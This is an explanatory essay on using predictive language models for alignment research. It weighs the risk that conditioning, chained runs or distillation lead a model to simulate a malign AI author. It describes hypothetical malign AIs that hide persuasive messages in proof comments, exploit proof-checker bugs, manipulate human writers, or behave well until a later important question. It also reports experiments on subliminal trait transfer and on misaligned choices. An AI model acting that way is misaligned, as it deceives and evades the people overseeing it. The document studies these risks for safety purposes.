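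If each of the four conditions has a one-in-eight chance, a natural world meets the chosen condition one time in eight and a malign AI meets it one time in four, which doubles the odds of a malign AI. Users could get the same result by asking for any one of the four to happen, since that has a natural probability of one half. In general, with k such conditions, each with natural probability c, the odds of a malign AI rise by a factor of (1/k)/c, or 1/(kc), where kc is the natural probability that one of them happens.

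Jermyn agreed and concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen still wanted a rigorous proof before giving up on randomising, in case randomising helps in more complicated situations.

The conditions also have to exclude one another, or the AI could arrange all of them. Lucassen's reply covers an AI that knows the list. An AI that didn't know it could have much less than a one-in-k chance of guessing correctly, so secrecy would add protection that randomising can't. Nobody knows how well a malign AI could guess such a secret, particularly since the people who developed these plans published them.

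### Asking for less

Users can also lower the risk by asking for no more than the model can do. If a model can't solve alignment, conditioning on a full solution makes a malign author more likely without making the model any more capable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring how good the model's work is under each, and stopping when it no longer improves. If the work gets better until c reaches 0.1 and then levels off, moving on to 0.01 would cut the chance of a natural world from 91 to 50 per cent without improving the work.

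This requires a reliable measure of quality, which much of alignment research lacks. It also becomes less useful as models improve. At first, users may have to ask only for what an ordinary researcher would produce. With careful conditions, they may then get work as good as any that a human society could plausibly produce. Beyond that, almost any condition that requires the model's full ability points to an AI author. For example, a user in 2025 could have conditioned a predictor on somebody proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, within two years. People had failed to prove it for more than a century and a half, and an AI wrote the proof that appeared in November 2026.

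*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more radical option, which is to ask a model how likely a statement is to be true instead of asking it for text. The model's training data would separate facts from reports of what someone claimed. A user could then ask how likely a training method is to produce honest models, instead of asking for the paper that a researcher would write about it. A malign AI's paper would count only as evidence that someone had made certain claims.

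This would avoid the direct problem of sampling a malign author's text. But Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for the step that sorts facts from claims, not a finished algorithm. Their safety argument covers only a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact. People would still need to come up with the statements to ask about, which is often the hard part of research.

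### Accepting only checked proofs

All these calculations are about keeping malign authors out. Hubinger and colleagues also considered letting them in and accepting only outputs that can do no harm, such as proofs that a computer can check. They thought this was unlikely to work because people don't know how to state most of what they want from a powerful AI as a theorem, and any checking system probably has weaknesses, especially if people look at the output.

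Since then, AI has written computer-checked proofs of major theorems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean. That November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean.

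No person could carefully read that much, but checking the proof didn't require it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then accepted the proof. None of these checks depends on who or what wrote the proof.

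If users of a predictive model choose the statement themselves and accept only valid proofs, a run with a 9 per cent chance of a natural world may be good enough. Doing a hundred runs is no longer a problem in itself either, because users need only one valid proof and a program can discard the failed attempts. This works only if nobody reads the rest of the output. For example, a malign author could still put a persuasive message in the comments.

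The checkers have weaknesses too, as the 2023 paper expected. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's central checker and its alternatives, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hadn't seen an agent do so without being asked. His answer was a checker whose correctness has a machine-checked proof, and the community used it on the Riemann hypothesis. An AI would need to be very capable to fool this checker and several separately written ones at once.

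An easier trick is to prove the wrong statement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of research agents in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. The proofs were valid, but they didn't prove what people had wanted. For *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an AI assistant helped write the Lean code, and the researchers reviewed whether the formal statements matched their original results. This division of labour is sensible because a checker can't do that review.

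Alignment research has no agreed statement to prove, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians can state precisely but haven't proved. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty proof of the main theorem in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on debate, but it couldn't have shown whether their definition of a stable argument fits the arguments that researchers actually make. Machine-checked proofs are therefore much more useful than they seemed in 2023 for the mathematical parts of alignment research, but they help little where people still have to work out what they want to prove.

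## Why one run's output cannot simply be fed into the next

Parallel runs can't produce research in which each step depends on the last. One could instead ask the model for one year of research, paste the result into a new prompt as if it already existed today, and ask for another year. Three runs would then give three years of progress, although each would predict only one year ahead.

Hubinger and colleagues object that a year of research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. The first run only requires researchers to have had a productive year, but the second requires a year's results to exist this morning when nobody was working on them yesterday. A malign AI could arrange this about as easily as anything else, so it becomes less likely that humans produced the research, but no less likely that a malign AI did.

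Suppose again that the model assigns a prior probability of 0.99 to a natural world, meaning one that no malign AI shapes. The result requested in the first run has a one-in-ten chance of coming about naturally. The table compares three parallel requests of this kind with chains in which importing each result makes the next conditional less probable.

| Approach | First run natural | Second run natural | Third run natural | All three natural |
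|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Chained runs, each import halves the probability | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Chained runs, each import divides it by ten | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

As before, a single request for all three results would produce a natural world 9 per cent of the time. The chain in the last row is worse because its final run has the same risk and the earlier runs add more.

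The last column assumes that the runs are independent. If they were as strongly correlated as possible, the chain in the last row would be natural 9 per cent of the time, the same as the single request. The constant factor of ten is also a simplification. It would be right if each new result had a one-in-ten chance and the earlier ones were as likely to arrive suddenly as gradually. If sudden arrival were ten times less likely than gradual arrival, the figure for the second run would already fall to 9 per cent. But one result can make the next much easier to reach, in which case the factor might be closer to two.

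The exact wording of the imported text doesn't matter much, because nobody, including a malign AI, could guess the wording of a ten-page paper in advance. Suppose the first run could have produced any of k equally good papers, and that a natural world has a probability q of containing one of them today. A natural world then contains the particular paper that was imported with probability q/k, and a malign AI that picks one of the k at random publishes it with probability 1/k. The ratio is still q, so the imported paper makes a malign AI more likely because the progress arrives early.

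Chaining is attractive because it would provide later research without the later years, but this also makes the conditional improbable. Users could avoid the improbability by dating the second prompt a year later and having it continue the same researcher's notebook. However, three such runs amount to one three-year prediction, and somebody in the predicted world may build a dangerous AI in the later years. With the yearly risks used earlier, which jump after the fifth year, extending a five-year run to ten years lowers the chance that no such AI appears from 99 to 77 per cent.

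### When the model works out that a model wrote the text

The effect has a limit because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out in a footnote, the model will eventually infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself produced the research.

Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent chance that a malign AI wrote the text, a 4 per cent chance that somebody pasted in a predictive model's work, and a 95 per cent chance that people wrote it. If either kind of AI would certainly meet the conditional, then a conditional with a natural probability of 0.001 reduces the chance that people wrote the text to 2 per cent, and raises the chance of a predictive model to 78 per cent and of a malign AI to 20 per cent. Making the conditional even less probable hardly changes these figures, because the two AI explanations already account for nearly all the probability.

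Text from another predictive model can still be malign, because that model may have been predicting a malign AI. If our model estimates that half of such predictors would have predicted one, the chance of malign text is about 60 per cent. The other predictor may also have been predicting a third, and so on, until the series ends with an AI that has its own goals. The paper's idea of conditioning on safer ways of building AI would be especially useful here.

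A different problem arises if the model infers that it wrote the text itself. If it then gives "however" a 90 per cent chance of being the next word, it will write "however" nine times out of ten, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. A forecast of 10 per cent would be just as well calibrated. Almost any continuation therefore counts as a good prediction, and the model may stop predicting what a human researcher would write.

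This should happen only if the model is better at telling its own text from real text than at writing realistic text. The authors expect it will be, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model could write a news story announcing the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate experiments. If it made the factors up, a model reading the story back could show that the story is false with one multiplication.

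Hiding the origin of the text from a capable model therefore seems unlikely to work. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that ignores where its input came from and predicts what would follow if that text were on the internet. They note that AI companies have commercial reasons to want this too, because a model that merely predicts its own next output is useless. Companies have similar reasons to fix a related failure, in which the model treats an improbable observation as a prompt and predicts a longer prompt. But a company could fix both failures and still have a model that attributes the text to some other AI.

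A model with goals might also exploit chaining by choosing early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. It couldn't do this if no run received another's output.

### Can current models recognise AI text?

Base models, which are pretrained on large collections of text but not trained further to be assistants, are the models most like pure predictors. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) compared base and assistant models by measuring entropy, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible next words. They gave the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers, and each of the other four models also had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

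Tests on OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with saved versions from each stage of training, examined where this effect comes from. The base version was no more certain on its own text than on other models' text. After training on example dialogues, the model was more certain on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning increased it. In the assistant models, the effect also grew with size, from almost nothing at two billion parameters to its largest at about 70 billion.

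Pretraining alone doesn't seem to produce this kind of self-recognition, which is good news for the predictive approach. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) recounts a similar earlier result, in which the assistant version of a small Llama model recognised its own text and the base version did poorly. However, feedback can affect a base model even if it doesn't recognise its own text. When Asvin G. and Lindsey made a base model favour its most likely next words, its predictions grew steadily more certain as it read its own output.

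Asking models directly gives more confusing results. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of them had written each of 2,000 short texts. Their accuracy was about what guessing would give. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7 per cent of the time, although those models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with these families.

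*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) showed that how well models recognize their own text depends heavily on the test. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. They also tended to identify whichever text they judged better as their own, so they did very well against weaker models and worse than chance against stronger ones. This tendency doesn't fully explain the results, because in the main paired test 21 of 23 model configurations were estimated to do better than chance against an equally rated rival. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples improved recognition, even in kinds of test not covered in training.

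The tendency to judge authorship by quality matters for chained runs because an imported result is supposed to be unusually good. But both experiments used only AI-written text, so they don't show that a model would attribute good human research to an AI. Two papers from November 2026 seem to disagree on that question. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes models as weak and biased at judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and argues that training them as assistants makes them worse at it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reaches the more worrying conclusion stated in its title. Both could be right if the newest models have improved.

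A model may also recognise imported text without saying so. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier answers and then asked the models whether they had written those answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 55 to 68 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and it never disowned an answer that was its own. With the most effective prompting, it caught 95 per cent of the cases where the researchers had altered its reasoning. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked a replaced answer as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. But when the researchers only asked models to continue, the models almost never said that anything was wrong. Users therefore can't infer from a model's silence that it hasn't recognised imported text.

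*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models compare a text with what they had intended to say. This mechanism would help less with chained runs, because a fresh run has no earlier intention to compare with a pasted paper and would have to rely on style and content. However, the argument about simulation risk requires only that the model suspects that *some* AI wrote the paper, and none of these experiments tests whether that suspicion leads it to predict a malign AI.

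### Sequential questions and chain of thought

In his 2022 follow-up on broad and deep problems, Jermyn seems more permissive. He wanted to rule out recursion, where the model predicts people who are consulting copies of the model, but he saw no problem with asking a question, reading the answer and using it to write the next question. He still warned against importing five years of research into the present, because the model would almost certainly infer that a powerful AI was involved.

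These positions are compatible if what matters is what must be true of the world for the next conditional to hold. Suppose the researchers in one predicted future wish they had spent more time measuring deception in small models, and the user then asks for a year in which researchers work on that. This conditional requires only that some people chose the topic. The earlier answer improves the user's choice of topic, but the conditional is no less probable than if the user had guessed the same topic.

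The distinction works for steering research but not so well for building on it. A question about why a new training method fails on large models presupposes that the method exists. If only an earlier run has described that method, asking the question carries that run's result into the next one, even if the user never pastes in the paper. A useful test is whether somebody could plausibly have written the prompt today without seeing the earlier answer. Prompts about deep problems, which are the reason for chaining runs, will often fail this test.

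Chain-of-thought reasoning looks like a harder case, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. Hubinger and colleagues accept it, provided that users know what kind of reasoner the model is predicting at each step. They think it helps by getting the model to predict a good reasoner and by splitting a hard prediction into easier ones, which lets the model use more computation.

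Probability theory explains why the improbability doesn't build up here. Let N be a natural world and x the text that the model might write next. Then:

P(N given prompt) = the sum over all x of P(x given prompt) × P(N given prompt and x)

When a model extends a text by sampling from its own predictions, the probability it assigns to a human author stays the same on average. A run that starts at 91 per cent may move towards a human author in one sample and towards an AI in another, as GPT-3.5 apparently did when it ended an essay by crediting "an AI writer", but writing more doesn't by itself lower the average. Feeding one run's output into the next breaks this rule because the model sampled the text from what it expected to exist next year, and the user presents it as something that exists today.

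The rule also fails when users select among the model's outputs. Suppose a model initially assigns a 91 per cent chance to a natural world, in which the author is human. A human author would write a brilliant argument 1 per cent of the time, and an AI author 50 per cent of the time. If the user samples until a brilliant argument appears and then continues from it, the chance of a natural world falls to about 17 per cent. The rule also assumes that the model treats its words as those of the author it is predicting. If it identifies them as its own, the earlier problem returns. The distinction between chain of thought and chained runs therefore holds for plain sampling from a pure predictor, but less well for the ways people actually use models.

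### Ways around the problem

A person could rewrite each result before passing it on. This would remove much of the model's style, and with it some of the evidence that an AI wrote the text. The speed of the work would still suggest an AI wrote it, because a year's worth would have appeared overnight.

Passing less from one run to the next is more promising. Suppose a complete paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing today, but its central idea has a one-in-five chance of having already occurred to somebody. If the next result again has a one-in-ten chance, importing the paper leaves about a 1 per cent chance of a natural world, while importing the idea leaves 66 per cent. MAKER's chained runs worked because each needed only a few lines from the one before, and handovers that short would suit a predictive model too. But the person has to read the paper and understand it well enough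 to extract the idea, and reading it may already be fatal if its author was malign.

Users could also ask the model how to divide the research. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on people finding promising ways to decompose alignment research, which is much more likely than people solving alignment. If a good decomposition has a 30 per cent chance of coming about naturally, that run is natural 97 per cent of the time. The user can then write three separate requests based on it. If each result has a 10 per cent chance of coming about naturally, all four runs are natural about 72 per cent of the time. The figure is 75 per cent for three parallel runs whose user already knew how to divide the problem.

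This is probably the best of the proposals, as long as each subproblem makes sense to somebody today. The first run is a weak point, because a malign author there could choose every later question. The predicted researchers might also report that they don't know how to divide the problem. Hubinger and colleagues warn that discovering this late could waste any lead a careful developer had, and add that more work now on how to divide it would make a model more likely to predict success.

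A human plan may not suit the model, either. The paper raises this problem for chain of thought, where the model has to break a question into parts that are easier for it, which may differ from the parts people find easy. Users could condition on a person with the model's strengths and weaknesses, but such a person would look suspiciously like an AI. They could also ask the predicted person to plan for an AI, but the prompt would then imply that AIs exist in that person's world.

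A commenter on *Conditioning Generative Models* proposed letting the predicted researchers run HCH themselves. The chaining would then happen inside a single run, so users would never have to present next year's work as today's. But if the researchers' assistants were models, the predictive model would have to predict AI output, possibly including its own, which is the recursion Jermyn wanted to exclude.

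It is also unclear how much research the inner tree would add. Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate such a world in detail, noting that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. A model might likewise guess what a million consultations would conclude without working through any of them. The answer would then be only as good as that guess, whereas real amplification carries out the reasoning in separate calls.

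## What training on AI-written answers does to a predictor

An AI-written paper in the prompt gives a predictive model one piece of evidence that AIs write such papers, and distillation can give it thousands more. Hubinger and colleagues consider most fine-tuning on example texts fairly safe for a predictor, because it continues pretraining with more text of the same sort. But they expect fine-tuning on the model's own outputs to make it more likely to predict what an AI would write.

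### A count of 100,000 answers

Suppose a team runs the 2018 training loop. A person answers 1,000 questions, a second network learns to imitate that person, and the networks then write 99,000 more answers. The team trains the model on all 100,000 answers in one format. Given a new question in that format and no other clue about the author, a calibrated predictor should assign a 99 per cent probability that an AI will write the answer.

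Other clues can lower this figure, but not by much. If the text so far contains something ten times as likely in human writing as in AI writing, the odds of an AI author fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, a probability of 91 per cent.

Without distillation, the model would start from a much lower figure. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Before 2022, the share was close to zero.

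An AI author may be harmless, but the training data can't fully determine which AI the model should predict. The answers could come from a helpful assistant, from a network that imitates a careful person, or from a malign AI that only pretends to take part in amplification, a case that Hubinger and colleagues mention. Training answers count against a possible author only if that author would have written something different. An AI that spoils one answer in 1,000 would have about a 1 in 10^43 chance of writing 99,000 good ones, so the data rule it out. But an AI that would write a bad answer only to some later, more important question fits the data as well as a harmless AI does, and adding more good answers doesn't change the odds between the two.

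Suppose the model gives each AI author a one in 1,000 chance of being malign. The chance that a text has a malign author is then 0.024 per cent if AIs write 24 per cent of such texts, and 0.099 per cent if they write 99 per cent. Suppose also that the conditional calls for an exceptionally good answer, which a malign AI would always write and which people and ordinary AIs would write 1 per cent of the time. The chance of a malign author rises to about 2.3 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. Distillation makes the simulation risk roughly four times as large in this example, but the result depends heavily on the one in 1,000 figure, which nobody has measured.

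The argument is weaker if a person writes every final answer, as H does in the basic version of the loop. The training set then consists of human writing that draws on AI-written subanswers, so it provides less evidence that an AI will write the next answer. But having a person write every answer loses the time savings that made the second network attractive.

It is also unclear how closely real models follow the count, though they seem to have the information they would need. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a model's internal activations clearly separate AI-written summaries from human ones, even when the texts are very short. *Represented but misread* found the same for German texts. When the prompt stated what share of the texts came from an AI, base models adjusted their answers about authorship too little, and most assistant models adjusted them too much. If a base model moved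 only half as far as it should in log-odds, from even odds towards 99 to 1, it would end up at about 91 per cent. But a proportion stated in a prompt may affect a model differently from one learned in training.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) comes closer to testing the argument. It tracks how two families of small open models describe themselves as they are trained. One of them was turned into an assistant using about 0.6 billion tokens of example dialogues, equal to 0.015 per cent of the 4 trillion used in pretraining, and this was enough to make it speak as an AI by default. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the tuned models largely went back to their earlier behaviour.

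So a little training data can change what kind of speaker a model writes as, at least within one format. However, the AI in the dialogues often explicitly denied being conscious, so the models didn't have to infer an AI author from the style or quality of the text. The models also had at most 1.4 billion parameters.

### Model collapse is about quality

The best-known danger of training on AI-written data is model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in generative models as developers use more and more AI-generated data to train each new generation. This danger does not depend on who the model infers wrote the data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023, and their 2024 paper made it widely known.

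A model trained on another model's answers can easily lose rare content. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers to a question use an unusual but valuable method, and the next model trains only on 100 answers picked at random from all the answers. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 uses the method. If every later model is trained in the same way and reproduces the proportions in its sample, the method has a more than 80 per cent chance of disappearing within ten rounds.

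Later work showed that much depends on whether developers throw the old data away. In the simplest case, each model estimates an average from a batch of samples, then generates the next batch. Let the expected squared error after the first batch be 1. If each model trains only on the newest batch, every round adds another 1, and the error reaches 10 after ten rounds. If each model trains on all the batches so far, the kth batch is only 1/k of the data and adds only 1/k² to the squared error. After ten rounds the error is:

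1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

The error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this constant. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that accumulating data avoids collapse rather than just delaying it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the previous result, although the two are partly about different questions. Accumulating data stops the error from growing without limit, but the synthetic batches are still much worse than real data. In the example above, ten batches of real data would have brought the error down to 0.1, while one real batch and nine synthetic ones leave it at 1.55.

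Keeping the old data does little to stop the model from expecting an AI author. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the share of real data still falls towards zero as synthetic data accumulate. After ten equal batches, of which people wrote only the first, a calibrated predictor gives a 90 per cent chance to an AI author, even though its error has barely grown. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data, the share people wrote in the count of 100,000 answers, makes a qualitative difference to collapse.

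This work gives a good reason to keep the human answers from every round of amplification and to add new ones, but it doesn't show that amplification would make a model worse. In the studies of collapse, each model trains mostly on samples from the one before. In amplification, several model calls contribute to each answer between rounds. If that improves the answers, the next model has better ones to learn from.

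### Traits that pass through numbers

A model can also pick up traits of the AI that wrote its training data, even when the data seem unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A student model trained on the teacher's numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal.

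In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of them. In one version, both the training examples and the test questions introduced the student as ChatGPT. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 8.9 per cent for a model without this training. When the test introduced the same student as Qwen, its real name, the figure fell to 0.9 per cent.

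The effect also depended on the training method. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small add-on. The preference was transmitted with some sizes of add-on but not others, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. However, Cloud and colleagues found their strongest and most consistent effects with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

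*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a student can pick up a preference from a teacher's numbers. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. To predict those numbers, the student learns a similar shift, which also makes it more likely to name owls. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but kept its instructions, students no longer picked up the preference from its numbers. Different models represent concepts differently, so a student from another family doesn't learn the same shift. Like Nief and colleagues, the researchers saw subliminal learning only when they trained a small add-on.

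The student may also learn a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested 30 traits in each category, such as favourite colours, under many conditions. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75 per cent of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so a developer who tests only for the teacher's known trait could miss the change.

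These results matter for amplification because each new model may well start from the same weights as the model that helped write its training data, which is when subliminal learning is most likely. If one round's model had a harmful trait, the next could inherit it even if people had read and approved every answer. The risk may be lower for a developer who retrains all the weights.

But the student doesn't seem to be inferring who wrote the numbers. If it were, a capable student from another model family should be able to do so too, and the effect would depend less on a shared origin. The teachers in these experiments also had their traits from the start, whereas the authorship argument concerns a model that starts to predict a malign AI even though no one has trained one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also notes that these studies can't show whether the student learns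 to prefer owls or only to mention them.

### Which AI the model expects

Training text about AI could affect how a model behaves when it writes as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the text related to AI. The first model trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

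The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios. Each scenario offered one aligned action and one misaligned action, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first column of the table, but not those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
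|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI. The documents about misaligned AIs did little harm, and none in the second column. Six language models wrote all the synthetic documents, so the documents' content, rather than their AI authorship, explains why one set raised the misalignment rate and the other cut it to 9 per cent.

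Much of the improvement survived further training as an assistant. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), some follow-up studies found that such effects persist through reinforcement learning, while others found that they mostly disappear when developers train the model to reason.

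This is encouraging for amplification, since it suggests that developers have some influence over which kind of AI a model expects. They could add documents about trustworthy AIs before distillation, much as the 2023 paper proposed conditioning on safer ways of building AI. But a malign AI that behaves well until it matters would also choose the aligned action in a short scenario with two options, so the experiment can't distinguish it from a trustworthy one. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model meant to predict a person would predict an AI instead. None of the experiments on collapse, subliminal learning or text about AI shows a model predicting a malign superintelligence.

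Developers also routinely train on AI-written text, often with good results. Blank and colleagues describe distillation as a prevalent tool in building language models. In Chen and colleagues' test, examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 closed most of a stronger model's safety gap. This is strong evidence that AI-written data doesn't have to make models worse, but it doesn't refute the authorship argument. Developers of an assistant want the model to write as an AI, but such a model is less useful to someone who needs predictions of human researchers.

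Selecting the best AI-written answers probably accounts for much of the benefit, but it also makes it hard to say what a model trained on them is predicting. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, no clear "camera" picks out only the answers that scored well.

### Removing AI text

The most direct fix is to remove AI-written text before pretraining. If AIs wrote 24 per cent of the pages, and a detector caught 95 per cent of those while wrongly discarding 2 per cent of the human ones, about 1.6 per cent of the remaining pages would be AI-written. A poor detector would hardly help. Visokay and colleagues tested one that caught only about 15 per cent of the AI-written text in languages other than English. With that detector and the same false-alarm rate, more than 21 per cent of the remaining pages would still be AI-written.

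Choosing well-known websites also helps, but less than using a good detector. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages from the web's most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least central. The overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, so filtering is becoming more important.

Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a model trained on a great deal of text about AIs, but none written by one, might learn that its camera doesn't pick up AI text, and so never predict any. If some AI text gets through the filter, a model is unlikely to learn that rule, because it no longer fits the data. Cutting the AI share from 24 to 1.6 per cent would still be worthwhile, because it makes an AI author fifteen times less likely before the model sees the prompt.

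Distillation would undo most of this. The model is supposed to learn from the networks' answers, so a team can't filter them out without giving up the method. Adding 99,000 of them brings the chance that a text in that format has an AI author back to about 99 per cent, however carefully the pretraining data were filtered.

### Labelling it

A team could keep the AI-written answers but label every answer as written by a person or an AI, then ask the predictor for an answer with the human label. Hubinger and colleagues suggest something similar for dates and web addresses. They would insert this metadata at random points in the training text, and they think developers should commit to never training on false labels. A team could insert authorship labels the same way.

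The labels would have to be extremely accurate. If 1 per cent of the 99,000 AI answers were mislabelled as human, those 990 answers would sit alongside 1,000 real human ones, so about half the answers labelled human would be AI-written. To bring that share down to 1 per cent, the team could mislabel only about ten AI answers. Labelling text from the web that accurately would be hopeless, but in distillation the team generated the AI answers itself and knows exactly which ones they are.

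Some evidence suggests that models can keep what they learn under one label separate from the rest. The wolf preference was overwhelming under one name and absent under another, and Šekrst's models mostly stopped speaking as AIs without the dialogue markers. But what a model learns from labels can also generalise badly. *Represented but misread* describes adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote news texts to a model's training data. The model then became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it tended to get the answer backwards on chat messages.

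Even if the labels work perfectly, the model may learn that answers labeled as AI-written are better than those labeled as human-written, and so do worse when asked for a human's answer. It would then be safer but would have lost much of what it gained from amplification. A label such as "a person with many assistants" might avoid this, but only if the model doesn't infer that the assistants were in fact AIs.

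### Training only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a cutoff date early enough to exclude anything written by an AI. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Talkie, which *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes as one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1930.

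To keep modern text out, Talkie's developers scanned old books and newspapers with conventional text-recognition software, because newer AI tools sometimes insert present-day facts. Telling a current model to write as if it were 1930 doesn't reliably remove what it knows about later events.

Even a strict date limit may not produce text that reads as human. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models can write passages that might have appeared in a given period. Talkie did better than other open models and even GPT-4o, but it was only moderately good at matching the style of a particular decade. Every model's writing still showed some of the style that language models share.

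A model trained only on text up to 1930 would give little probability to a language model having written anything, but its training data would contain nothing about alignment. A cut-off at the end of 2021 makes more sense, since AI text was still rare and the data would include some early alignment research. Training such a model seems feasible. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series with a separate model for every year from 1999 to 2024, built to test forecasts without training the model on later text. But data from before 2022 would lack almost everything researchers have learned from modern chatbots. Adding the later work would bring in recent text, some of it AI-written, and distillation would again add thousands of AI answers.

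### A malign AI with human writers

All three repairs aim to make the model predict text that a person wrote. Hubinger and colleagues object that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants, which they consider perhaps fatal to the first repair. Such text would have a human author, so it would pass any filter and correctly carry a human label. An early cut-off date helps somewhat more, but mainly because a malign AI was less likely to exist at the time, and that advantage shrinks if the model has to predict future research.

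Having to work through people might still make it harder for such an AI to succeed. Halving its success rate would raise the chance of a natural world from 50 to 66 per cent in the earlier calculation, which used a conditional with a natural probability of 0.01. But the objection assumes a superintelligence, which this obstacle might barely hinder.

Amplification would also give a malign AI an easy way to influence the next model through H. If the model predicted what a malign AI would write for even one subanswer, H would read that text just before writing an answer that the next model would be trained on.

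## Amplification as a prediction of its own result

Training on AI-written answers causes a second problem, which can arise even if no AI is malign. H, the human in the loop, reads the model's subanswers before answering, so a model that predicts H's answer is partly predicting its own influence on H. Hubinger and colleagues warn that such a model may predict itself. Several different answers could then each be correct because the model gave them.

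### One fixed point or two

A fixed point is an answer that stays correct after the process that depends on it has run. For amplification, the fixed point is a model M whose answers match those of Amp(M), the combination of H and M, so another round of training doesn't change M's answers.

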